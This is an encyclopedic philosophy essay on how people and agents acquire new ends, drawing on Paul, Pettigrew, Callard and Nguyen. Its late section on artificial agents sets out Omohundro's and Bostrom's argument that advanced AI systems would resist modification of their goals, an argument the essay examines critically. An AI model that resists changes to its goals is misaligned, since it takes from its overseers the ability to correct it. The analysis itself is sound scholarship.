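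The psychologist Paul Silvia thinks that people find something interesting when it strikes them as new or complex and they also feel able to understand it. In one of his experiments, people found an obscure poem more interesting if they had been given a hint about what it meant. If he is right, interest is weaker evidence of what is worth valuing than Millgram hopes. A newcomer's interest in a subject shows that there is something in it she could come to understand, but the same is true of many crossword puzzles. And a subject may bore her only because she hasn't been given a hint that would help her understand it.

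*Trajectories of subject-interests development and influence factors in higher education* reports that children start school with a high level of interest in their subjects and lose much of it as they go on. Some researchers blame schools for not suiting the needs of adolescents. Others think that pupils are concentrating on the few subjects they care about most. A girl who loses interest in geography may be learning something about her own ends if she is concentrating on what she cares about most, but she may only be learning about her school if it doesn't suit her needs.

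Whether an interest lasts seems to be related to needs that people already have. *The relevance of basic psychological needs and subject interest as explanatory variables* reports that Minnaert and colleagues questioned people five times over six months and found partial support for the idea that people are more interested in what they are doing when it meets their needs for competence, independence and connection with others. These needs may explain how a student came to care about chemistry without being what she now cares about. She could feel just as competent, independent and among friends in a good course on Roman law, yet she would usually be upset if someone moved her there. This counts against an instrumentalist reading of the finding, on which the needs are the real ends and the subject is a means to them.

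### Finding a passion or developing one

O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton (2018), in *Implicit Theories of Interest*, distinguished people who think interests are there from the start and only have to be found from people who think interests develop. In three of their five studies, those who thought interests were fixed were less interested in subjects outside the ones they already liked, whether the psychologists measured the belief or induced it. In another study, people with this belief were more likely to expect that once they found their passion they would never run out of motivation.

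The psychologists also had people who said they were very interested in black holes read a much more difficult article about them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do You Discover Your Passion, or Cultivate It?* Those who thought interests were fixed lost more of their interest, and the gap was largest among people who found the article hard to understand. It is unknown whether changing someone's belief about whether interests are fixed has any lasting effect. *Fanning the Flames of Passion*, a related study from 2021, found that people who think passions develop are more likely to say they will take steps to cultivate one. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show whether those steps work, and it isn't a replication of the 2018 results.

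If the results hold up, a person's theory about her ends affects what she can learn about them. Someone who thinks her passions are already inside her will take a difficult article as a sign that black holes aren't one of them, and won't read enough to find out if she was wrong. The animator risked the same mistake without holding that theory. However, the people who kept reading weren't necessarily better judges. Some of them may not have been suited to astrophysics, and those who gave up saved time.

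### Recent work on new goals

Until recently, experimenters mostly studied how people pursue goals, not how they come to have them. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) starts from the observation that people can treat almost anything as a success. A crossword has no connection with food or money, but someone who decides to finish one will be pleased by each word she fills in. The paper proposes that a person at first has to keep a new goal in mind and check each result against it, which leaves her less attention for learning how to achieve it. As she gets used to the goal, she reduces it to a simpler rule she can apply without much thought. The experiments supported this account.

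It is good evidence that people can treat an outcome as valuable without having enjoyed it before. But the experimenters chose the goals, and the participants presumably adopted them because they had agreed to take part. They learned to treat certain outcomes as successes, as players do in a board game, without needing to ask whether the outcomes were worth anything. This is closer to Shemmer's idea of deciding to want something than to Michelle's discovery.

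*Subjective functions* (2025) tries to explain how people choose goals when nobody gives them one. It proposes that they select goals by the prediction errors they expect from pursuing them, where a prediction error is the difference between how well something turns out and how well one predicted it would. Roughly, people prefer goals at which they expect to keep doing better than they predicted. This would help to explain why people get used to success and why they like things to improve, and it resembles Millgram's suggestion that pleasure responds to change. Experiments have yet to show whether the theory predicts the goals people actually choose. If it does, an instrumentalist could claim that people have had one fixed end all along, to be pleasantly surprised, though that would be a strange description of the volunteer who sits with dying patients.

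### Blaming the watermelon

Dickinson's dislike of watermelon came from experience, and it changed what he wanted for breakfast. But the dislike was a mistake, because the wine had made him sick. He could have tested this by eating watermelon on ten evenings without wine. If he hadn't gotten sick, he would have had good reason to distrust his nausea, even if it persisted. So experiments can sometimes show that a change in what someone values rests on an error about causes.

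It is much harder to see how an experiment could show that a change was correct. We can say that a full rat is right to work less for food, because it doesn't need any, and that it is wasting its time on the light, because the light does it no good. In both cases we judge what the rat has learned by a need it had before it learned anything, as an instrumentalist thinks we should. We have no such need to judge by in the case of the newspaper editor and her readers. A psychologist could find that she still thinks the arguments are worth having after ten years, but that wouldn't show she was right, because the effect of a drug that made her care about stamps might last just as long.

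## Since 2014: Choosing an experience whose value you cannot yet know

The newspaper editor could argue with her readers once before deciding about the next argument, but people can't try out having a child in this way. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't choose such experiences rationally in the way they usually suppose. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have known without it and also changes what they most want.

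### What a prospective parent can't know

Decision theorists recommend choosing by expected value. For each option, one estimates how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies that by its probability, and adds the results. A bet that wins $105 or loses $100 on a coin toss has an expected value of $2.50, so it is worth taking for someone who cares only about the average.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, considers a couple who are wondering whether to have their first child. Her argument goes roughly like this:

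1. The couple want to decide on the basis of what it would be like for them to have a child.
2. To do that by expected value, they need at least a rough value for the experience.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
4. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can't know its value.
5. So the couple can't rationally choose to have a child on this basis, and they can't rationally choose to remain childless on this basis either.

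To support step 3, Paul uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Paul adds that Mary can't know beforehand whether red will delight or terrify her. Descriptions don't help much. For example, being told that Vegemite tastes a bit like Marmite is useful only to people who have eaten Marmite.

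Playing safe doesn't help either. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can order the steak to avoid a bad fish dish, but only because she has some idea how bad the fish could be. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad it could be.

Paul allows that people can rationally have children for other reasons, such as needing an heir or help on the farm. She also accepts that, if her argument is right, it is not rational for people who can't have children to grieve because of what they think parenthood would have been like for them, though their grief needn't be wrong or unreasonable from their point of view. This is hard to believe of a woman who has watched her sister raise three children, and it suggests that Paul's argument requires more knowledge than people need.

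Several philosophers have attacked step 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. This reply saves the definition but means that fewer prospective parents are in Mary's position. Nomy Arpaly attributes the problem to ordinary failures of imagination. Most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they could have worked it out.

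Step 4 is weaker. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box. Everyone who has looked inside is glad they did, but none of them can describe what they saw. It is reasonable to look, so a person can know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, they add that a new experience usually resembles familiar ones enough for people to estimate how desirable they would find it. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience would be like for her. That is true, but then the conclusion covers only one of the ways people choose.

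### Averaging over the unknown value

Richard Pettigrew's reply, *Transformative experience and decision theory*, makes this other way of choosing precise by treating the value of an unfamiliar experience as one more fact a person is uncertain about. To decide whether to become a parent, she needs to list the values parenthood might have for her and estimate how likely each one is, but she doesn't need to know what parenthood is like.

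Suppose a woman reads a survey of people like her in which 70% of parents put a high value on being a parent and 30% put a low value on it. The percentages are Pettigrew's, and the scores here are invented. Say that her life without a child is worth 50, that a high value is 80, and that a low value is 20. The expected value of having a child is then

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62,

so she should have one. But if the unhappy parents are much unhappier, and the low value is −30, the expected value is 56 − 9 = 47, and she should not. It therefore isn't enough to know how many parents are glad. She also has to know how glad or sorry they are, on a scale that she can match to her own life. This is the part of Paul's objection that survives, since she argues that a label such as "disgusting" doesn't tell anyone how intense the disgust will be.

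Real surveys are less encouraging than Pettigrew's imaginary one. Paul reviews research in which parents with children at home report, on average, somewhat lower life satisfaction than other people, though the results are mixed. It can also be hard to know which survey to use. In an invented example from Sarah Moss, half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided whether to have an epidural doesn't know which figure applies to her. Pettigrew can say that she should average over both possibilities too, because a reasonable estimate is enough for a decision even if it isn't knowledge.

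Paul's deeper worry is that choosing by statistics is inauthentic. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but remains childless because statistics suggest it would not. Many people share the worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study by Oktar and Lombrozo in which people considered two possible partners, one who was a better match on paper and one they felt more drawn to. Most leaned towards the second.

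Pettigrew replies that Sally would be using the survey as evidence about herself, not deferring to the majority. If she learned that the respondents' tastes were completely different from hers in everything else, she would stop relying on it. The animator would be doing the same if she asked a colleague about advertising work. Pettigrew's reply seems right. Sally's own feeling that a child would make her happy is evidence too, and his method doesn't require her to ignore it.

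### Whose values count?

The woman's values may also change once she has a child. Bykvist asks whether she should decide by her present, career-driven values or by the family-oriented values she expects to have later.

Pettigrew gives each of these a weight and takes the weighted average. In his example, a person who now prefers time with friends to time with family knows that adopting a child would reverse that preference. Suppose, again with invented scores, that she now values a life with a child at 30 and a life without one at 60. If she adopts, she will value the life with a child at 90, but if she doesn't, her values will stay as they are.

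| Weight on her present values | Weight on her later values | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 48 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 72 | 60 |

The choice depends entirely on the weights, which the arithmetic doesn't determine. One suggestion is to give more weight to later selves whose values resemble one's present values. A left-wing voter could then largely ignore the right-wing views she may hold at seventy. But by the same rule, people without children could refuse to have any simply because parents care about different things, and Pettigrew thinks that something would have gone wrong if they did. Asking which values a potential parent would prefer to have doesn't help, because she is now glad to care most about her friends and, as a parent, would be glad to care most about her family.

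Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew treats a person's future self like somebody else whose interests she has to balance against her own. Some people do see their future selves this way. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expected to inherit a fortune and feared it would corrupt him. He told his wife that if he lost his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

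The calculation also leaves out why the values change. Suppose Fehige's drug would make the woman assign a value of 90 to a life of stamp collecting. With a weight of 0.7 on her later values, she should take the drug as readily as she should adopt. Most people would give more weight to the later values if she had learned something about children, and less if a chemical had altered her. To set the weights sensibly, we have to be able to distinguish these cases.

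### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own proposal does not use the weights. She thinks a prospective parent should stop asking how good parenthood would be and instead decide, in words Philosophy Break quotes, "whether you want to discover how your life will unfold". Wanting to make that discovery for its own sake is a reason to have a child, and preferring the life one knows is a reason not to.

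This makes the choice rational, but curiosity seems a poor reason to become a parent, since it leaves out concern for the child. Paul could reply that this objection is moral and applies equally to people who have children to make themselves happy. Agnes Callard argues that a wish to discover how one's life will unfold doesn't help a person choose between two transformative experiences, because both would satisfy it. Someone deciding between a monastery and a family will learn something new either way.

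Discovery is also an end the person already has, so an instrumentalist can accept Paul's proposal as it stands. Paul explains how someone could reasonably begin, but not what would count as having learned that parenthood is worthwhile.

### Acting on a value one only half understands

Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value. Someone who wants to appreciate wine starts with only a vague idea of what there is to appreciate. She goes to tastings anyway, partly because her friends are going and partly because she suspects wine has something in it she can't yet taste. Callard calls such a reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a better one. The beginner understands part of it now and will fully understand the rest only if she succeeds.

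In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of the book, Callard (2018) distinguishes the wine drinker's case from joining a gym in order to want to exercise. The person at the gym already values health and is trying to bring her inclinations into line with it, whereas the wine drinker has no earlier value from which she could work out what good taste in wine would be. Callard thinks her standard belongs to the person she is trying to become, whom she "looks up to" and tries to understand. The future need not cause the past on this view, because her present desires cause her to go to the tastings. But whether those desires are on the right track depends on what an experienced taster would see.

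Callard's account also makes parenthood look less abrupt. According to *Aspiration*, a review of her book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Callard rejects the idea that people make one decision to be changed and then simply let the change happen. Prospective parents often spend years thinking and learning about children, and the decision is only one part of this process.

Practical induction starts from experiences a person has already had, such as the animator's three films. Callard explains what the animator was doing before she had made any of them, and why it can be reasonable to continue when the early evidence is bad. Millgram needs a similar explanation of why a beginner in Classics shouldn't give up in the first month.

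But an aspirant can aspire to something worthless. A recruit to a cult also looks up to the person he hopes to become, finds the teachings obscure, and blames himself for not yet seeing their point. If only a full believer can judge whether the recruit is on the right track, the recruit will never have grounds for leaving. So Callard's account needs some form of practical induction by which people can learn when to stop. For example, a recruit who has studied hard for five years and understands no more than he did in the first month has good reason to suspect that there is nothing to understand.

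### Trying a part first

In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram advises starting with the parts of a big goal that are most likely to disappoint, which is one way to learn more before committing oneself. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions before Paul did, made a related suggestion. She thought that people can't make such decisions rationally but can still make them reasonably, by reducing the break with their old life and keeping a way back. For example, a couple considering marriage can first live together.

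The advice works best for parts of an experience that would be much the same on their own. Someone who can't bear to be woken at night can find this out by looking after her sister's baby. Paul would reply that waking up for one's own child is different, and many parents would agree. Washing dishes in one's own restaurant may also be less dull than washing them in somebody else's. So a person who hates the trial learns less than it seems, unless what she hates would be just as bad in the full experience.

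Enjoying a trial can also mislead a person, since a pleasant weekend with a niece includes none of the worry of being a parent. And some goals, such as learning Classics, are dullest at the start, while their value comes from how the parts fit together. Trials are therefore better at revealing particular obstacles than at showing whether the whole would be worthwhile.

Small steps can also change the person who takes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that having coffee with a new acquaintance transforms nobody, nor does having dinner after that, but decades later the relationship may have changed everything. Each step left the person free to stop, as Ullmann-Margalit recommends. But each step also made her a little more attached, and so a little less able to judge whether to stop.

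### Sour grapes and scores

A person may come out of an experience with new ends without knowing whether she learned them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was interested in people who stop wanting something because they can't have it, but don't notice that this is the reason. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Suppose that medical schools turn a woman down and that a year later she thinks medicine would have been a dreary life. She may have learned this from talking to tired doctors, or she may be protecting herself from disappointment, and either would feel much the same to her.

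Addiction can also give a person a new end. Harry Frankfurt distinguished an unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't want his drug, from a willing one, who approves of wanting it. The willing addict came to want the drug through experience and is happy with the result. If that were enough for learning, he would have learned that the drug is worth having. The experiments on wanting without liking are one reason to doubt that he has learned this, but some addicts also like their drug.

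Something has obviously gone wrong in these examples. C. Thi Nguyen describes a more respectable way to acquire ends. In *Value Capture* (2024), he tells of John and Shelley, who went on a European holiday with a relative of his. They wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship. He calls this value capture. It happens when someone's values are subtle or still forming, her surroundings offer a simplified version of them, and she lets that version govern her choices without adapting it to herself.

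Nguyen's best evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to compare places with different missions, such as corporate law or work for poor local communities, and this often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants came to assume they should go to the highest-ranked school that would take them. Some were only responding to employers, who also read the rankings. But according to Espeland and Sauder, a majority seemed to care about the rank itself.

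Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that a value taken over unchanged from an institution is unlikely to fit the person who adopts it, because institutional measures are made to suit distant officials who need to compare things. Medieval English landholders measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big one was. Large governments prefer acres, which officials can compare without local knowledge. Nguyen accepts that people can get values from others. A friend taught him to hear what was exciting in jazz, and he then developed tastes of his own. He also thinks value capture can be voluntary, since people buy Fitbits in the hope that the numbers will motivate them.

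Nguyen uses *Practical Induction* to explain why fit matters. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of managing harder and harder climbs, and it made him miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and found that he came home restored. A captured person skips this kind of trial and adjustment.

This is a good use of Millgram's idea, but it leaves room for an instrumentalist explanation. Nguyen says that readers who distrust talk of flourishing can take him to mean that adjusted values lead to a more emotionally positive life. On that reading, elegant climbing was a means to feeling better. To count the change in values as learning in Millgram's sense, Nguyen would have to say that the misery was evidence against caring so much about difficulty, and not just an unpleasant effect of it.

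Nguyen's work also raises a problem for Millgram. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen argues that people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have looked into something enough. Anyone who can make a system of ideas feel clearer than it is can therefore get them to stop looking too soon. A score can also easily produce the elation that Millgram treats as a sign to carry on. A Fitbit, for example, shows its owner exactly how well he has done every day, which is feedback that opera doesn't provide.

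Nguyen's book *The Score* (January 2026) extends the idea to language apps and academic publishing. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says value capture happens when "the simplified version takes over". The book opens with his own case, which 99% Invisible's *The Score* retells. As a young philosopher, he came to assume that success meant publishing in highly ranked journals. He grew so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left the profession, and then decided to ignore the rankings and follow his curiosity. Boredom led him to correct the mistake, as Millgram would hope, but it took years, and a philosopher who enjoyed climbing the rankings would have had no such warning.

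### How could someone tell?

An obvious test is whether the new value survives reflection. This test rules out the unwilling addict's desire for the drug, but not the willing addict's. Callard explains why reflection is so limited here. Someone who asks whether a thing she values is really valuable is already biased in its favor. If she sets that value aside and asks what a person without it ought to think, the answer is about someone else. She can do better by checking the new value against her other values, but this may not reveal the problem. Nguyen describes academics who would still say they care about truth and understanding, but who judge each article they write by how many people cite it. They could reflect on their stated values at length and find nothing wrong.

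Waiting to see whether the person is glad afterwards is no better, since people can be glad of almost any change once it has altered their standards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments should steer people towards choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this test is little help when the choice changes how the person judges.

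Further experience is a stronger test, at least when the person can go back and forth between the options. If a medical school offers the disappointed applicant a place and she finds medicine fascinating again, her year of disdain was probably sour grapes. Elster suggested that preferences which have merely adapted to a person's circumstances tend to change back when the circumstances do, whereas preferences based on having tried both options are more stable. John and Shelley could leave their Fitbits at home for a month and see whether they missed the opera. The test is unreliable for addicts, because a month without the drug is miserable whether or not the drug is worth having, and parents can't take it because they can't go back to being childless.

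Other people's testimony can help if they reached their views independently. If a thousand applicants all prefer the top-ranked law school because they read the same magazine, their agreement is little more evidence than one applicant's opinion. Parents tell each other that having children was worth it, but becoming a parent may have changed them all in the same way. Paul notes that new mothers and new fathers both go through large hormonal changes. The most useful witnesses are people who reached the same judgement in different ways, or who tried something and gave it up. Someone who left law after ten years at a famous firm may know what the ranking leaves out, though people who leave are not a representative sample either.

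It also helps to know how the change came about. Joshua Schechter argued in a 2024 chapter, whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, that learning where a desire came from can undermine it, just as with a belief. One test is whether the person would have come to value the thing whatever it had been like. The fox would have called any grapes sour if they hung too high, the drug would have made its user love stamps however dull they were, and the applicants would have wanted whichever school the magazine ranked first. Michelle's new interest, by contrast, depended on what the work was like. She would probably not have been thrilled by a plastic tree, or by one that needed no skill to revive.

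Michelle's enjoyment depends on what the work is like, but that doesn't prove the work was worth doing. An allergic rash from a cat also depends on what the cat is like, and nobody thinks the rash is a judgement about cats. An instrumentalist can say that Michelle's enjoyment is a more pleasant reaction of the same kind. So knowing where a new value came from can give someone a good reason to distrust it, but a respectable origin doesn't show that the value is correct.

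Parental love is a hard case for this test. Most parents would have loved almost any child they happened to have, so their love doesn't depend much on what the child is like. Something may simply have attached them to whichever baby they were holding. Or they may have learned that any child is worth this much care, in which case it makes sense that they would have loved a different child as much. If adoptive parents come to the same view without a pregnancy or a birth, the biology of childbearing can't be the whole explanation. But they too have spent years looking after a child, and that may be enough to attach people to anyone.

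## Since 2008: Formal models and artificial agents that meet the unforeseen

A woman who expects parenthood to change what she cares about might refuse to have a child for that reason. Some writers on artificial agents have generalized this thought, arguing that an intelligent agent will try to keep its goals as they are. If the argument holds for every rational agent, an agent that lets itself learn new goals from experience is making a mistake.

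### Why an agent might guard its goals

Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short version of the paper, Omohundro imagines a system that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The system would then work against what it used to care about. If it can foresee this, it has good reason to prevent arsonists from changing its code.

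Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a similar argument about final goals, which are what this reference calls ends. It goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has an end that concerns the future.
2. If it still has that end later, it will go on working towards it, but if it has a different end by then, it will work towards that instead.
3. So a change of ends would make its present end less likely to come about.
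4. The agent judges every option, including a change to its own ends, by its present ends.
5. So it has a reason to prevent the change.

There are exceptions. An agent might adopt a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from attacking. It might delete part of a goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds the example of a system so poor that it accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products. In each case the change serves the agent's present ends, as it did for Shemmer's farmer, who gave himself a desire to help his neighbour so that he could harvest his own corn.

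Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their ends drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those ends are. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests she may already want to become a person who cares about somebody in that way. This "old end" description is as hard to refute as the ones about the blender.

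The case for practical induction denies step 4. Someone might deny it because the same argument fails for belief. Suppose a man is sure that his brother is honest. If he looked at the bank statements, he might change his mind and then act on what he now considers a falsehood. By his present beliefs, that would be a change for the worse, so the argument gives him a reason not to look. But he wants to know whether his brother is honest, and his present belief is only his best answer so far. If Michelle's ends are likewise her best answers so far about what is worth doing, she can welcome an experience that corrects them. If there is nothing for ends to be right or wrong about, the comparison with belief fails and step 4 is hard to resist. The argument that relies on step 4 therefore can't show that instrumentalism is true, because it already assumes something very like it.

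Bostrom could accept this. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, and he leaves open whether a fully rational agent would need anything more. He wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a machine that single-mindedly pursued a fixed goal would be just as dangerous even if philosophers considered it irrational.

Even as a prediction, the argument is weaker for agents that want several things. In a 2025 essay, *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes describes a man who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament and would certainly refuse a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is. Byrnes thinks such resistance is a very strong default but not inevitable, because an agent can have other desires that lead it to accept or even seek a change in its desires. People often look back on such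 changes and think they have grown wiser, though Byrnes admits that a cynic would call this rationalisation.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Step 4 also assumes that an agent's present ends give some guidance on whatever it will meet. This is easy to assume in standard decision theory, where the agent starts with a complete list of possibilities and learns by ruling some out. Awareness growth, which means learning of a possibility one had not thought of, adds to this list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who could weigh the chances of drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not of finding a continent he had never imagined.

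Karni and Vierø define a possibility by the consequence each act would have. Suppose the newspaper editor can print a story or put it online, and thinks readers will either praise it or ignore it. There are then 2² = 4 possibilities. If she discovers a third consequence, that readers might argue about the story, there are 3² = 9. If she instead discovers a third act, emailing it to subscribers, there are 2³ = 8. A new consequence adds possibilities to the old ones, while a new act splits each old possibility into finer ones.

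Their rule for adjusting probabilities is that the ratio between any two old possibilities stays the same. Suppose the editor thought that an online story had a 0.6 chance of praise and a 0.4 chance of neglect. She then learns that readers might argue, and gives this a probability of 0.25. The other two share the remaining 0.75 in their old proportions:

0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 for praise, and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for neglect.

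Praise is still one and a half times as likely as neglect. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because if she later ruled out arguments, ordinary Bayesian updating would return her probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine the 0.25. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities people start with either.

They also prove a result about value. If the agent satisfies their axioms, its new utility function agrees with the old one about every old outcome and every gamble among old outcomes. But the axioms put no limit on what the new outcome is worth. Say that praise is worth 100 to the editor, neglect is worth 0, and an argument is worth some unknown amount *u*. Putting the story online is then worth

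0.45 × 100 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.25 × *u* = 45 + 0.25*u*.

If printing it is worth 50, she should put it online only if *u* is more than 20. Her old preferences are compatible with a *u* of −200, which makes the online story worth −5, and with a *u* of 500, which makes it worth 170. She can't find out which is right by studying her earlier choices between praise and neglect.

The theorem shows that the editor's ranking of old outcomes doesn't determine the value of a new one. An opponent of instrumentalism who wants to prove that genuine novelty is possible must also show that nothing else in her old ends determines that value. The theorem doesn't show this, because the model treats each consequence as a single item with no parts. If the editor already cares about sleep, sales and clever company, she may be able to estimate *u* by asking how much of each an argument brings.

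The model also leaves less room for learning than Millgram does, since it assumes that an agent never changes its ranking of old outcomes. An editor who discovers arguments and then finds silent praise dull violates one of the axioms, and so does MacIntyre's chess player if the candy loses its appeal. In a later model, Karni and Vierø (2016) let agents anticipate discoveries and assign a utility to consequences they can't yet imagine. This could represent the editor's hope or wariness about surprises in general, but she couldn't use it to judge whether this particular surprise is worth her time.

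The ratio rule is controversial. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that its general version fails and that no plausible restriction will save it. She thinks we have to consider the attitudes people were already disposed to have towards possibilities they weren't aware of. An invented case shows how a problem could arise. The editor thinks a friendly comment came from a reader (0.6) or a rival's staff (0.4). Then she hears of computer programs that imitate friendly readers. If she gives this possibility 0.25, all of it should arguably come from the reader's share, because the evidence for a reader is equally good evidence for a program. That leaves 0.35 for a reader and 0.4 for the rival's staff, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 0.875. A defender of the rule could reply that the editor has learned a fact about the evidence as well as a new possibility.

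Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises her picture of what is possible, and only then extends her beliefs to the new possibilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, thinks philosophers have no satisfactory account of how beliefs should change in such cases.

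de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism can cope after all, because becoming more aware is a matter of drawing finer distinctions. On this view the editor always had the possibility that readers would respond, and she can now tell praise from argument. This resembles the instrumentalist's search for an old desire general enough to cover a new case, and it leaves a similar gap. Suppose a response of some kind was worth 40 to her, and she now thinks praise and argument equally likely. If 40 was right, the two values must average 40, but they could be 40 and 40, or 100 and −20.

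Limited awareness is also a reason for an agent not to commit too early. *Open-minded updatelessness* discusses AI systems that might commit to a bargaining strategy before realizing that others could view fairness differently. An agent that commits to a detailed goal runs a similar risk, and may regret the goal even by its own standards. It could commit to a vaguer goal, but one vague enough to suit every future gives little guidance in any of them, as Millgram argued about health.

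### A corridor with a fifth square

Sometimes an agent has to replace its whole picture of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that has to keep a space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new picture may not include atoms, and then the agent no longer knows what its goal requires.

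De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. The agent matches each state in its new model with one or more states in the old model, and gives the new state the value of its match. It looks for matches that make the two models behave alike. For example, if the agent moves left, both models should predict that it ends up in matching states and sees the same thing there.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searched for a match between the old and new corridors ten times from random starting points. The best match paired each end with the same end of the old corridor, and split the middle square about evenly between the two old squares that were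 not at an end. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

The translation is easier to follow if every square has a value. In this table, the old squares have invented values of 0, 10, 20 and 30.

| New square | Matching old square | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 |
| Second | Second | 10 |
| Third | Half second, half third | 15 |
| Fourth | Third | 20 |
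| Fifth | Fourth | 30 |

Each new value is an average of old values, so nothing in the new corridor can be worth more than 30 or less than 0. If the middle square turns out to contain a piano, the translation makes that square worth 15, the same as if it held a broom, because neither object affects how the agent moves or which end it sees. So translation preserves an old goal but can't produce a new one. To learn that pianos are worth playing, an agent would need some way for playing one to affect its values.

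De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. Another difficulty is that an old goal may have several equally good translations. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Armstrong points out that the everyday idea of temperature developed into two concepts, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. He also describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it later becomes able to change the words, it can put "happy" on an unsmiling face, and its training doesn't settle whether its goal was about the face or the word.

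Armstrong and his colleagues want an AI in this position to notice the problem and come up with several possible meanings of its goal. The choice between them then has to rest on something other than the old goal, such as advice from people. Armstrong is encouraged by the way people have extended moral ideas, for example from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Translation could explain that extension if the campaigners worked out what equality had meant all along, but not if they learned something new about who deserved it.

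### Can a machine learn a final goal?

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, takes up this question directly. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself that it should usually hold on to its queen. But it will give up the queen to win the game, so the queen is only a means, and nobody needs to explain how it learned to value winning because its designers supplied that goal. Petersen sets out a reason to think that no machine could learn such a goal:

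1. Learning is more than change. A blow to the head that happened to improve someone's thinking would not have taught her anything.
2. To learn, a system has to adjust itself in response to feedback, which measures how far it falls short of some standard.
3. So to learn a goal, it would have to adjust the goal to meet a further standard.
4. But then meeting that standard was its final goal, and the goal it adjusted was only a means.

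This is close to Callard's puzzle about how a person can be guided towards a value she doesn't yet have. Step 4 is the weak point. Millgram thinks that pleasure corrects ends without being their purpose, just as looking in the refrigerator can correct a belief about milk without being the purpose of that belief.

Petersen replies, without challenging step 4, that a machine can have a fixed final goal and still learn its values, provided that the goal is mysterious enough. In an example he borrows from Bostrom, a machine has to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine can study the writer to improve its guesses. Bostrom comments that this kind of learning changes only the machine's beliefs about its goal. He is surely right, since the machine is finding out a fact about what the envelope contains.

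Happiness is different, because no sheet of paper says what it consists of. Petersen's example is Scrooge, who may have given up hoarding money for a new end, or may have been after happiness all along and found out that spreading good cheer was a better way to be happy. He thinks that a person or machine can work out a vague goal like this by balancing many simpler values until they fit together as well as possible. He illustrates this with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between a post at Columbia and an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the options on ten objectives. Petersen imagines three, with these scores:

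| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

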